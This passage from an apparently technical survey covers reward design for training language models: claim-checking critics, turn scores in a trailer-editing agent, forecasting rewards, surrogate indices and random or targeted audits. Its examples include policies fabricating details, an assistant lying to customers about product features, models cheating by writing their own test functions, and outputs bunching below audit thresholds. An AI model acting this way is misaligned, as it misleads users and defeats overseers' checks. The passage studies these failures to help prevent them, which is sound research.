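where the policy $\pi_g$ writes output a for prompt s, the critic $\pi_c$ picks criterion c, and R is 1 if the output meets it. With a perfect critic, one check would be enough. Suppose a report makes 30 claims and three are false. Checking one at random would find an error 10% of the time, while a critic that found one 60% of the time would make the same single check six times as useful.

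In biographies of eight sentences, this raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training with a check on every fact reached 86.7% and needed about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the critic's method. The researchers also varied the critic and the checking tool, using a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
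|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic, random verdicts instead of the tool's | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic, real verdicts | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic, real verdicts | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The second row is the best evidence in this section that a tool caused an improvement. When random verdicts replaced the real ones, the critic's choices were worthless and the policy ended up slightly worse than before. The method has no known answer for a whole biography, so its outcome reward is the tool's verdict on one claim.

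The frozen critic appears to do marginally better than the trained one, but the policy achieved this by stating fewer facts, and it also learned to avoid the kinds of claim that the critic tended to flag. Late in training, about 19% of the claims flagged by the frozen critic were false, compared with about 40% for the trained critic. If those figures describe the same runs as the table, the frozen critic was barely better than choosing claims at random, because around 18% of all claims were false by then. Updating a critic as the policy changes has the same benefit as updating a process judge in mathematics.

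Wu and colleagues tried the same approach with code, where the critic proposes a test that it predicts the program will fail. The average score on a set of coding benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, slightly above the 55.9 from training on a fixed collection of tests. The method ran 192,000 tests during training instead of 7.9 million.

FactScore, the checking tool for biographies, uses a language model to compare each claim with passages from Wikipedia. The researchers also used it for their final measurements, so a policy that learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes would appear to improve. FactScore also can't penalize a biography for leaving out something important. In the water-pipe report, a critic with access to the town's records could catch a false repair cost, but a report with only true claims could still omit the cheapest option.

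### Step scores in a long editing task

All these agents answered questions or wrote short texts. A study from October 2026 used much longer work, and it shows most clearly what can happen when step scores and outcomes diverge. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to edit movie trailers. They made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 tasks from six of the films for testing. There were four types of task:

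| Task | What the agent does | Average turns before training | How the result is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the clips for a stretch of the trailer | 22 | Overlap with the clips in the released trailer |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled clips in order | 15 | Agreement with the released order |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each clip starts and ends | 22 | 40% agreement with the released timing, 60% model judge |
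| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions | 87 | Model judge only |

The agent's tools let it view frames, analyze sound and check that its files are valid. Those checks can confirm that a video plays and has the right length, but not that the trailer is good. To assess quality, the researchers relied on the released trailers and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged results both with and without being shown the released version.

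A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn three times as +1, 0 or −1. The advantage for turn t of rollout i is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome, $r_{i,t}$ is the average turn score, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at the same turn across the group. One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout its 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, then reduced it to zero over the next ten.

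| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Rollouts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and fixed turn scores | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and fading turn scores | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

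With a fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. The agent had learned to inspect more footage and reason at greater length, and it often used up its 100-turn budget before delivering anything. On Rough Cut tasks it averaged 85 turns, compared with 38 for the agent trained on outcomes alone.

The judge's instructions may explain this, since they give +1 for discovering something relevant and 0 for a routine file operation. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight rollouts look at another useful clip and the eighth saves its finished selection. If the judge treats saving as routine, the eighth gets a normalized score of −2.47, which lowers its advantage by 1.24. The repetition penalty couldn't prevent this, because it applied only when the agent ran exactly the same command and got the same result three turns in a row.

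Fading out the turn scores fixed most of the problem and gave the best overall result. Still, the outcome reward alone produced about four fifths of the total improvement, raising the result from 0.284 to 0.413. Nearly 90% of the further gain, to 0.447, came from Fine Cut.

Zhao and colleagues plausibly suggest that turn scores helped most on Fine Cut because outcome rewards work worst when an attempt mixes many good and bad turns. In the untrained model's Fine Cut attempts, 17% of turns were labeled good and 36% bad, whereas only 9–12% were labeled bad in the other tasks. However, the judge that labeled these turns also supplied the turn scores, and it couldn't listen to the audio even though most of Fine Cut concerns sound.

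The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Content Selection scores come from a direct comparison with the released trailer, and they fell from 0.821 to 0.482 with fixed turn scores. Choosing every available clip would have scored 0.478. Neither this comparison nor the count of rollouts that ran out of turns requires a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplies all of the Fine Cut scores and about half the weight in the overall score. A different model gave the turn scores, which reduces the risk that the policy learned to match a single judge's preferences, but both are Google models and may share preferences. Each method also had only one training run.

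The researchers also tested feedback on every token, with no outcome reward. They gave a frozen copy of the starting model either the reference answer or a suggested next action, and trained the policy to imitate the copy's predictions. The overall score was 0.277 with reference answers and 0.044 with suggestions. With suggestions, the agent stopped after about 12 turns, and in a third of attempts it never looked at an image. The denser feedback didn't make up for the missing outcome reward, although the comparison isn't quite fair because these runs used only an eighth as many rollouts as the others.

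Fading out the turn scores also requires an outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues saw the outcome score fall in the fixed-weight run, then chose when to reduce the turn scores. For the last 20 updates, only the outcome reward remained. A developer could do the same for the database migration, using turn scores to teach the agent to inspect the records and then rewarding it only for the final comparison of the two databases. With the accountant's question, fading out the step scores would leave no reward.

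## Waiting for real outcomes

Developers can't delay a training run until the results of the accountant's choice are known, so researchers have started with events that resolve within days or weeks. For slower outcomes, they have tried simulations, citation counts and predictions from early signals.

### Scoring a forecast

When a policy forecasts an event, its reward can come from the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome z, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

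$$(p - z)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.64 and 0.36.

A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects to lose

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected loss is lowest when p = q. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9. Many simpler scores lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between p and z, the expected loss would be 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so a forecaster would do better by exaggerating. Unlike the coherence checks described earlier, the Brier score also compares forecasts with what happened.

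But a single event is a very noisy test. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and two rollouts forecast 0.7 and 0.9. When the event happens, which is 70% of the time, the overconfident forecast has the lower loss, 0.01 against 0.09. The accurate forecast does better on average only because its advantage is larger in the other 30% of cases, where its loss is 0.49 against 0.81. The average gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 84 such events.

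GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group containing just these two forecasts, a gap of any size between their rewards becomes advantages of +1 and −1. The overconfident forecast then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, so training pushes the policy towards overconfidence.

### Training on events that have already resolved

Developers can avoid waiting for new events by hiding the outcomes of old ones from the model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, business and economics. For each question, the model saw only news published before a cutoff date and wrote four responses, each ending in a probability. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which didn't see the forecasts, determined the outcomes from later news.

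The reward was the log score, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. It also favors honest probabilities but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Turtel and colleagues subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which avoids the problem above.

They tested the policy on 500 later questions made the same way and on 293 questions people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

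| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven untrained forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

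The trained model beat one about seven times its size. But the starting point was poor, since always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Some of the gain may also come from learning how often such events happen. If a quarter of the questions resolved as yes, a forecaster who always said 25% would score 0.188 without reading any news. The comparison didn't include such a forecaster, so it is unclear how much the trained model learned about individual events.

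The answers to questions about past events can also leak to the model. Turtel and colleagues used only events that resolved after the model's pretraining data ended, and they excluded articles with missing or ambiguous dates. These filters would still miss an article that its publisher later updated without changing the date.

The model that determined the outcomes could also make mistakes. It never saw the forecasts, so the policy couldn't influence its answers, and Turtel and colleagues treat its errors as noise. But if the model tended to answer "no" whenever it found no article, the policy would learn to forecast probabilities that were too low.

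### Training on live questions

The answers to live questions can't leak because they don't exist yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. One example asks whether the day's highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. At 8 p.m. an agent searches the web and states a probability for each question, and the system stores its rollouts. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the results, gives each rollout a reward of −(p − z)², where p is the stated probability and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and updates the policy.

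They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. The models also improved on questions in other formats, such as predicting a price, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions.

The agents may have partly learned where to find good forecasts. They could visit prediction markets, where the odds already combine many people's forecasts, and Han and colleagues leave open how this affected the policies. An agent that learned to find and copy those odds would improve on these tests, but it would have no odds to copy when the accountant asked for advice.

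On average, the system could not retrieve results for 35.65% of the questions the next evening, and it dropped them. This can bias training if one kind of outcome is easier to find. Suppose 30% of events happen, and the system finds results for 90% of the events that happen but only 50% of those that don't. Then 44% of the remaining questions resolve as yes, and a policy trained on them would learn to forecast 44% instead of the correct 30%. Requiring results by the next day also excludes most questions that matter to the town, such as whether its pipes will last another decade.

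The policy also changes while developers wait for results. On Han and colleagues' schedule, each batch of rollouts comes from a policy one update older than the one it trains. Developers can correct for this by weighting each rollout by how much more or less probable it has become, but the weights soon become extreme. If each token in a 1,000-token rollout became 1% more probable, the whole rollout would become about 21,000 times as probable. GRPO-style algorithms weight each token separately and cap the weights, so they learn less from old rollouts, which is manageable when results take a day but not when they take five years.

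Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem because they could use an event's outcome to score any forecast of it, including one a new policy makes years later. Advice can't be scored this way, because nobody can observe how the accountant's life would have gone after different advice, only how it went after the advice they received.

### Passing a late result back to the steps

A Brier score is still a single number for a whole rollout. Two methods from 2026 use the outcome, once it is known, to evaluate individual steps.

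Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, ask how much more likely the policy would have been to take an action if it had known how the rollout would end. They add the final observation to the prompt for each step and compute

$$u_t = \frac{\text{score of action } a_t \text{ with the outcome in the prompt}}{\text{score of action } a_t \text{ without it}}$$

where the score is based on the average log probability of the action's tokens. They divide each ratio by the rollout's mean ratio, limit extreme values and multiply the result by the final reward. Suppose a rollout has two actions. One goes from a score of 0.2 to 0.6 once the outcome is known, and the other stays at 0.5. Their ratios are 3 and 1, so their weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Finally, the method compares each action's weighted reward with those of other actions taken from the same situation. If every rollout for a task earns zero,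 the weights have nothing to multiply and the steps get no signal.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, compare the policy's steps with steps from successful rollouts. An embedding model turns each situation and action into a vector z, so that differently worded versions of the same search lie close together. The method then finds the scoring function v that best separates the two sets of steps:

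$$\max_v \Big[\operatorname{mean}_{\text{successful steps}} v(z) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{current steps}} v(z)\Big]$$

The scores of two steps can differ by at most the distance between their vectors. This limit makes step scores less noisy than rollout outcomes but adds some bias, because a good search and a bad one may have similar wording.

Both methods add their step scores to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The table shows results for the first method with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the second with a 7-billion-parameter model.

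| Method | Task | GRPO | GRPO with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RELACE* | Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.9% | 96.4% |
| *RELACE* | Simulated online shopping (WebShop) | 71.4% | 79.4% |
| *From Outcomes to Actions* | Questions that need web searches | 39.5% | 44.1% |
| *From Outcomes to Actions* | Crafting game (TextCraft) | 87.0% | 93.0% |

Not all of the gain in *RELACE* comes from hindsight. GiGPO, an earlier method that only compares actions taken from the same situation, had already reached 90.9% on the household tasks and 73.8% on shopping. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from another paper's runs, but they tested the ratio more directly themselves. On shopping, success was 75.8% when they used only the score with the outcome in the prompt, and 79.4% when they divided that score by the score without it.

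They describe the weights as measures of relevance, not of causal contribution. Knowing that the database migration ended with a complete customer table would make the step "open the customer table" look more likely in hindsight, even if a different step prevented the records from being lost.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the step scores alone, using a fixed set of successful rollouts collected beforehand. It performed only slightly worse than the model trained on outcomes. They suggest using this method for open-ended tasks and for tasks whose outcomes are expensive to evaluate. The successful rollouts had been identified using known answers, so outcomes still anchored the training, but developers needed them only once. A company could do something similar with migrations that have already run for a year without trouble. As with the discriminator trained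 on human demonstrations, the risk is that the policy learns to resemble past successes without doing the work.

None of these experiments involved a real delay. The household tasks lasted at most 50 steps, the shopping tasks at most 15, and a program reported success at the end. If someone found a fault in the migration after three months, the method in *RELACE* would also need the old version of the policy, because it computes both scores with the version that took the actions.

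### Advice with a simulated future

Turtel and colleagues chose events that don't depend on the model's forecasts, but advice usually changes what happens. If the policy tells the accountant that they have a 10% chance of finishing nursing school, they may never enroll, and the forecast then loses only 0.01. If it tells the town that the old pipes will burst, the town may replace them, and the policy is then penalized for a useful warning. Rewarding accurate forecasts can therefore teach a policy to discourage people or to withhold warnings that would work.

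Developers could instead reward advice for how well things turn out, but people usually rate advice before they know. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed raters a simulated outcome first. Their main test used a shopping assistant that could see a table of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and picked the better conversation in each pair, either immediately or after learning, for example, whether the purchase met the requirement. They ran similar tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

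Training on immediate feedback taught the assistant to mislead. In one example, it told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when none of the three did. The assistant trained with simulated outcomes said that none had it. The researchers then tested two 8-billion-parameter assistants on 200 people:

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
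|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. People who used the first assistant therefore did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, yet their immediate ratings were just as high.

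An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can change those expectations by lying. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the assistant can't change the simulator's errors. That removes the incentive to mislead the rater, but the assistant can still learn to recommend options that the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well. If a simulator wrongly treats nursing courses as lasting one year, it would show the accountant earning a nurse's salary in the second year, and the rater would reward the bad advice.

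In the shopping test, the simulator had the facts it needed because the outcome came from the true product table, but no such table exists for the accountant's future. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages. Simulated outcomes would probably help most where the facts are available and the main danger is that the policy hides them.

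### Citations as a delayed signal

Research has a public record of delayed outcomes, because later papers cite the earlier ones they use. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They trained a judge to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts. They then used the judge to reward a policy that proposes research ideas.

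A 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 64.7% to 80.9% on papers from 2025, which were published after the training period. Part of the improvement came from more consistent choices, because a pick counted only if the judge made the same choice with the papers in either order. One small untrained model scored 5.3% on the main test, where random guessing would give 25%. Tong and colleagues also tested pairs of papers linked to the same researcher or on closely matched topics. The judges still gained 8 to 12 percentage points, so they hadn't learned only to recognize famous authors or fashionable subjects.

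For the policy, the judge compared every pair of ideas in a group, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models then compared the trained policy's ideas with those of the starting model:

| Judge used as the reward | Wins for the trained 30-billion-parameter policy | Wins on later seed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |

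Training against the untrained judge already produced most of the improvement over an even 50%. Citations added 8.5 to 12.5 points. But the evidence for the ideas comes only from model judges, since nobody carried them out or waited to see whether they were cited, so the policy may have learned to write abstracts that model judges rate highly.

Citations are also an incomplete measure of good research. Tong and colleagues note that some important papers get few citations at first, so an early count will miss them. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) uses a related signal, how closely a proposal resembles papers published later. The paper acknowledges that this signal favors mainstream and incremental work, and that a good original idea can score badly because nobody pursued it.

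### Predicting a distant outcome from early signals

Economists face the same delays when they evaluate job training or schools. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combined several early results into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The index is

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s,\ X = x]$$

where Y is the long-term outcome, S the early signals and X what was known about each person beforehand. Researchers estimate the index from older records that contain both the signals and the outcome. In a new experiment, they measure only the signals and compare the average index of people who received the program with that of people who didn't.

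Suppose older records show that people who enrolled in a course within six months of getting career advice earned $4,000 a year more after five years than similar people who didn't enroll. If a new version of the policy raises enrollment from 20% to 30%, the index predicts an average gain of 0.1 × $4,000 = $400 a year.

In a California job-training experiment, this worked well. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the actual outcomes. In the final version of the paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out three conditions:

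- Whether someone received the program must be unrelated to their prospects, once the researchers account for what they knew beforehand. Random assignment ensures this.
- The program must affect the long-term outcome only through the early signals, a condition called surrogacy.
- The link between signals and outcome must be the same in the old records and the new experiment.

Testing surrogacy requires long-term data from the experiment itself, and optimizing the signals is likely to make it fail. A policy rewarded for enrollment could urge everyone to enroll, including people who will drop out with debts. If enrollment rose from 20% to 60%, the index would predict a gain of $1,600 a year, even if the extra students ended up poorer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of experts from online platforms and universities, gives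 a real-world example. Past experiments may show that people who are active after seven days tend to remain active after 60. A team that sends everyone a notification every seven days will raise activity at seven days without having the same effect on activity at 60.

The index can also mislead before anyone optimizes it. Part of the $4,000 may reflect savings or determination people already had when they enrolled. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how total engagement can rise while retention falls. A change might greatly increase use among loyal customers and slightly reduce it among those close to canceling.

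Such reversals seem to be rare in ordinary product tests. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. They also cite a Facebook test that removed penalties on clickbait and similar material for some users. Those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

Some evidence suggests that optimizing an index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. A rule based on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, while a rule based on a surrogate index gave results similar to one based on actual revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the last two rules had little statistical power. A targeting rule also has far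 less freedom than a language model, which can try thousands of ways to persuade people to enroll.

The workshop's experts agreed that a platform needs at least some long experiments to validate an index, and that an index may become outdated as the changes it evaluates evolve. PRIME could retrain its judge in every round, but updating an index of five-year earnings for a new policy would take five years. Developers could use a shorter outcome instead, but it might miss the students who later regret the change.

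## Checking a sample of outputs during training

A career adviser could read the policy's reply to the accountant in ten minutes, and an engineer could inspect a database migration in an afternoon. But a training run may produce hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so an audit applies such a check to only a few. Unlike most of the stronger judges described earlier, the audits in these experiments change the reward.

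Developers must choose how many rollouts to audit, which ones to audit, and what reward to give a rollout that fails. These choices depend on one another, because a penalty large enough when developers audit every rollout may be far too small when they audit only one in twenty.

### Why training logs can't replace audits

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that developers can't avoid audits just by studying their logs more closely. They compare two worlds with the same fixed checker, which accepts every correct response. In the first world, every response it accepts is correct, and in the second, some are wrong. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so both worlds produce the same logs, including the rewards and gradients. An alarm based on those logs would go off as often in the first world as in the second.

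By the same argument, no correction computed from the logs alone is guaranteed to reduce wrong responses without also reducing correct ones, because the logs would look the same if the correct and wrong responses were swapped.

The theorem covers monitors whose only information about correctness is the checker's verdicts. The log-reading agent in CHERRL found most of the planted biases quickly, but it could use information from outside the reward to recognize self-praise as irrelevant to a medical answer.

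Suppose the checker accepts 50% of responses and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 60% but 30% of accepted responses are wrong, the reward goes up while the share of correct responses falls to 42%. The wrong share can also keep growing, since wrong responses have more influence on each update as they become more common among the accepted ones. Moya and colleagues show that audits can reverse this, but only if their correction is stronger than the ordinary reward's pull towards errors.

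Researchers also use the word "audit" for a kind of check that takes less effort. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to recognize exploits from a reward model's internal activations. The classifier then checks every response and scales down the reward of suspicious ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut cheating on coding tasks from 56.9% to 18.4%. But the classifier is also a learned judge, relies on the reward model's activations, and stays frozen while the policy trains. It may therefore share the reward model's blind spots, which a trusted check on a sample is meant to avoid.

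### How much of a rising score is real

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a policy's gain its judge should not have given it. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps on general requests, using judges of similar size from the same two families. The reference score was the average of two larger reward models. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they calculated the unsupported share of the gain:

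$$1 - \frac{\Delta z_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta z_{\text{proxy}}}$$

Here $\Delta z_{\text{proxy}}$ is the rise in the proxy score since the start of training and $\Delta z_{\text{ref}}$ is the rise in the reference score. If the proxy score rises by 2 and the reference score by 1.2, 40% of the gain is unsupported. A value above 100% would mean the work got worse.

By the end of training, the unsupported share was 41% to 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% to 66% for the Llama policies. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The reference score in that run leveled off around step 370, rather than falling as it had in many of the earlier experiments with model judges. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty.

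The two judges each chose the better answer in 79.8% of test pairs, but they led to very different behavior. The researchers asked each policy about some 300 things that don't exist, such as an invented law called the Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act. An honest reply would say that the policy couldn't verify that the thing existed. They also asked 300 real factual questions.

| Policy | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves real questions unanswered | Answers real questions correctly |
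|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen judge | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen judge | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama judge | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama judge | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The Qwen judge gave higher scores to confident details, and its policies almost always made them up. The Llama judge gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and its policies usually explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. For example, a policy trained with the Qwen judge might invent the length of the nursing course, while one trained with the Llama judge would tell the accountant to contact the school.

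The paper describes both fabrication and deflection as learned behavior, but the starting models already fabricated in 83% to 95% of cases. Training with the Qwen judge mostly removed the little honesty they had. The shift to deflection was much larger and left one policy answering only 2% of real questions correctly.

Both judges gave answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion about the same score as other answers, although their reference score was much lower. The policy gave such answers about as often after training as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that training increases the flaws a judge rewards, while flaws it only fails to penalize persist without growing. So before training, a developer could look for what the judge over-rewards by comparing answers that get the same reference score but different proxy scores.

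They also measured some of this score inflation by removing one feature from an answer and scoring it again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain when the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen judge, but at most 4% under the Llama judge. A general fix for formatting would therefore have helped with only the Qwen judge.

### How often to check, and how large a fine

For the audits, Wang and colleagues used the Qwen policy with the Qwen judge. Each rollout had a probability p of an audit. Without one, its reward was the proxy score. With one, its reward was

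$$R = z_{\text{ref}} - F \cdot \max(0,\; z_{\text{proxy}} - z_{\text{ref}} - \tau)$$

The audit replaces the proxy score with the reference score, then subtracts F times any amount by which the gap between the two scores exceeds a tolerance τ. The tolerance was set so that 90% of the starting model's answers had gaps below it. Suppose a water-pipe report has a proxy score of 2 and a reference score of 0.5, and τ is 1. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. With F = 20, an audit lowers the report's reward from 2 to 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = −9.5.

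The researchers compared audits of 2%, 5% and 20% of rollouts, and adjusted F so that p × F was always 1. Above the tolerance, one more point of unsupported score earns 1 if there is no audit and loses F if there is one. On average it earns

$$(1-p) - pF = -p$$

so inflating the score further doesn't pay at any of the three rates. The economist Gary Becker's theory of crime would predict equal deterrence along this line, with a larger fine making up for fewer checks.

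The reference score was no longer a neutral measure because the audits put some of it into training. The main results therefore come from two Gemma models that compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's.

| Rollouts audited | F | Trained policy preferred | Unsupported share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
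| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% | 0 (no fine) | 68.0% | 37% |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| All | 0 (no fine) | 75.7% | −26% |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones, by about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate. Rare severe audits halved the unsupported share, so the policy's score was less inflated, but its answers barely improved.

The likely reason is noise, because at the 2% rate about ten of the 512 rollouts in each step are audited, and the few that are fined dominate the update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at the 2% rate, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. More frequent audits also teach the policy more directly what the reference judge prefers. This second effect seems smaller at the 5% rate, since audits added 1.4 points without fines and 4.3 with them. It could explain more of the result at the 20% rate, where there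 was no run without fines for comparison.

The expected fine is the same at every audit rate, but the cost of auditing rises with the rate. Raising the rate from 2% to 5% added 3.7 points, while raising it from 5% to 20% added only 0.5 and took four times as many audits. The best rate is uncertain because each setting had three runs and results at 5% varied considerably, but a developer who pays for each check would have little reason to choose 20%.

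Two fixes that need fewer resources than audits produced worse answers than training without audits. The Gemma judges preferred the trained policy 60.4% of the time when training included a length penalty, and 61.4% of the time when the reward was the lower of the Qwen and Llama judges' scores.

### Picking suspicious rollouts

The targeted version audited an answer whenever the Qwen judge scored it much higher than the Llama judge did. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the starting model's answers would be audited, but the judges disagreed more as the model changed during training, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%.

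Targeted audits may well be better than random ones, though the paper concludes that the two are equally efficient. It bases this on the improvement per thousand audits, which was about 0.28 percentage points for random audits at the 5% rate and 0.26 for targeted audits. This comparison favors the smaller random program, because additional audits bring diminishing returns. At the 20% rate, random audits improved the result by only 0.08 points per thousand, and targeting beat them by 1.7 points with less than half as many audits. Targeting also led random audits at 5% by about two points, with an uncertainty range from −1.0 to 5.3. The fairest test would compare targeting with random audits at the same 8.2% rate, but the study didn't include one.

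A fixed audit rule gives the policy something to avoid. Tax researchers look for *bunching*, an unusual number of people reporting incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. By the same test, there were 3.7% more of the policy's outputs than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The range for the difference is −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only a weak sign of avoidance. The audit rate also went up, so the policy did not escape targeted audits on a large scale.

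A calculation in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) illustrates how far audit avoidance might go. An artificial agent reports how much each factor influenced a decision, choosing the report with the highest expected score. When reporting more influence made an audit more likely, the agent hid 36.9% of the factors by reporting zero. It also hid a sizable share when only the top-ranked factors were audited. When every factor had at least a 10% chance of an audit, regardless of what the agent reported, about 98% of the reports were truthful.

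This agent could calculate its best response exactly. Real language models adapted much less unless the researchers showed them a table of the rewards. Still, the result supports adding some random audits to a targeted program. Random audits would also find problems that the targeting rule misses, such as an exploit that fools both judges equally.

### What a caught rollout should receive

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that, in coding tasks, the penalty and the choice of rollouts to audit can each decide whether audits work at all. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by writing its own test function, which the quick check ran. A program that passed the quick check earned a reward of 3.5, and a well-formed program that failed it earned 0.5. The audit ran the full set of tests. At the start of this training,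 the model already cheated in about a quarter of its rollouts.

Giving a caught cheat 0.5, the same reward as any other failure, can fail to discourage cheating. In a group of 16 rollouts with four cheats and twelve honest failures, an audit that catches all four cheats leaves every rollout with a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. The group no longer reinforces the cheats, but it doesn't push the policy away from them either, and uncaught cheats in other groups still get 3.5.

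Li and colleagues instead reflect the pass reward a around the failure reward b:

$$c = 2b - a = 2 \times 0.5 - 3.5 = -2.5$$

The table shows the effect on the group's advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation.

| | Group mean | Advantage of each cheat | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Caught cheats get 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
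| Caught cheats get −2.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

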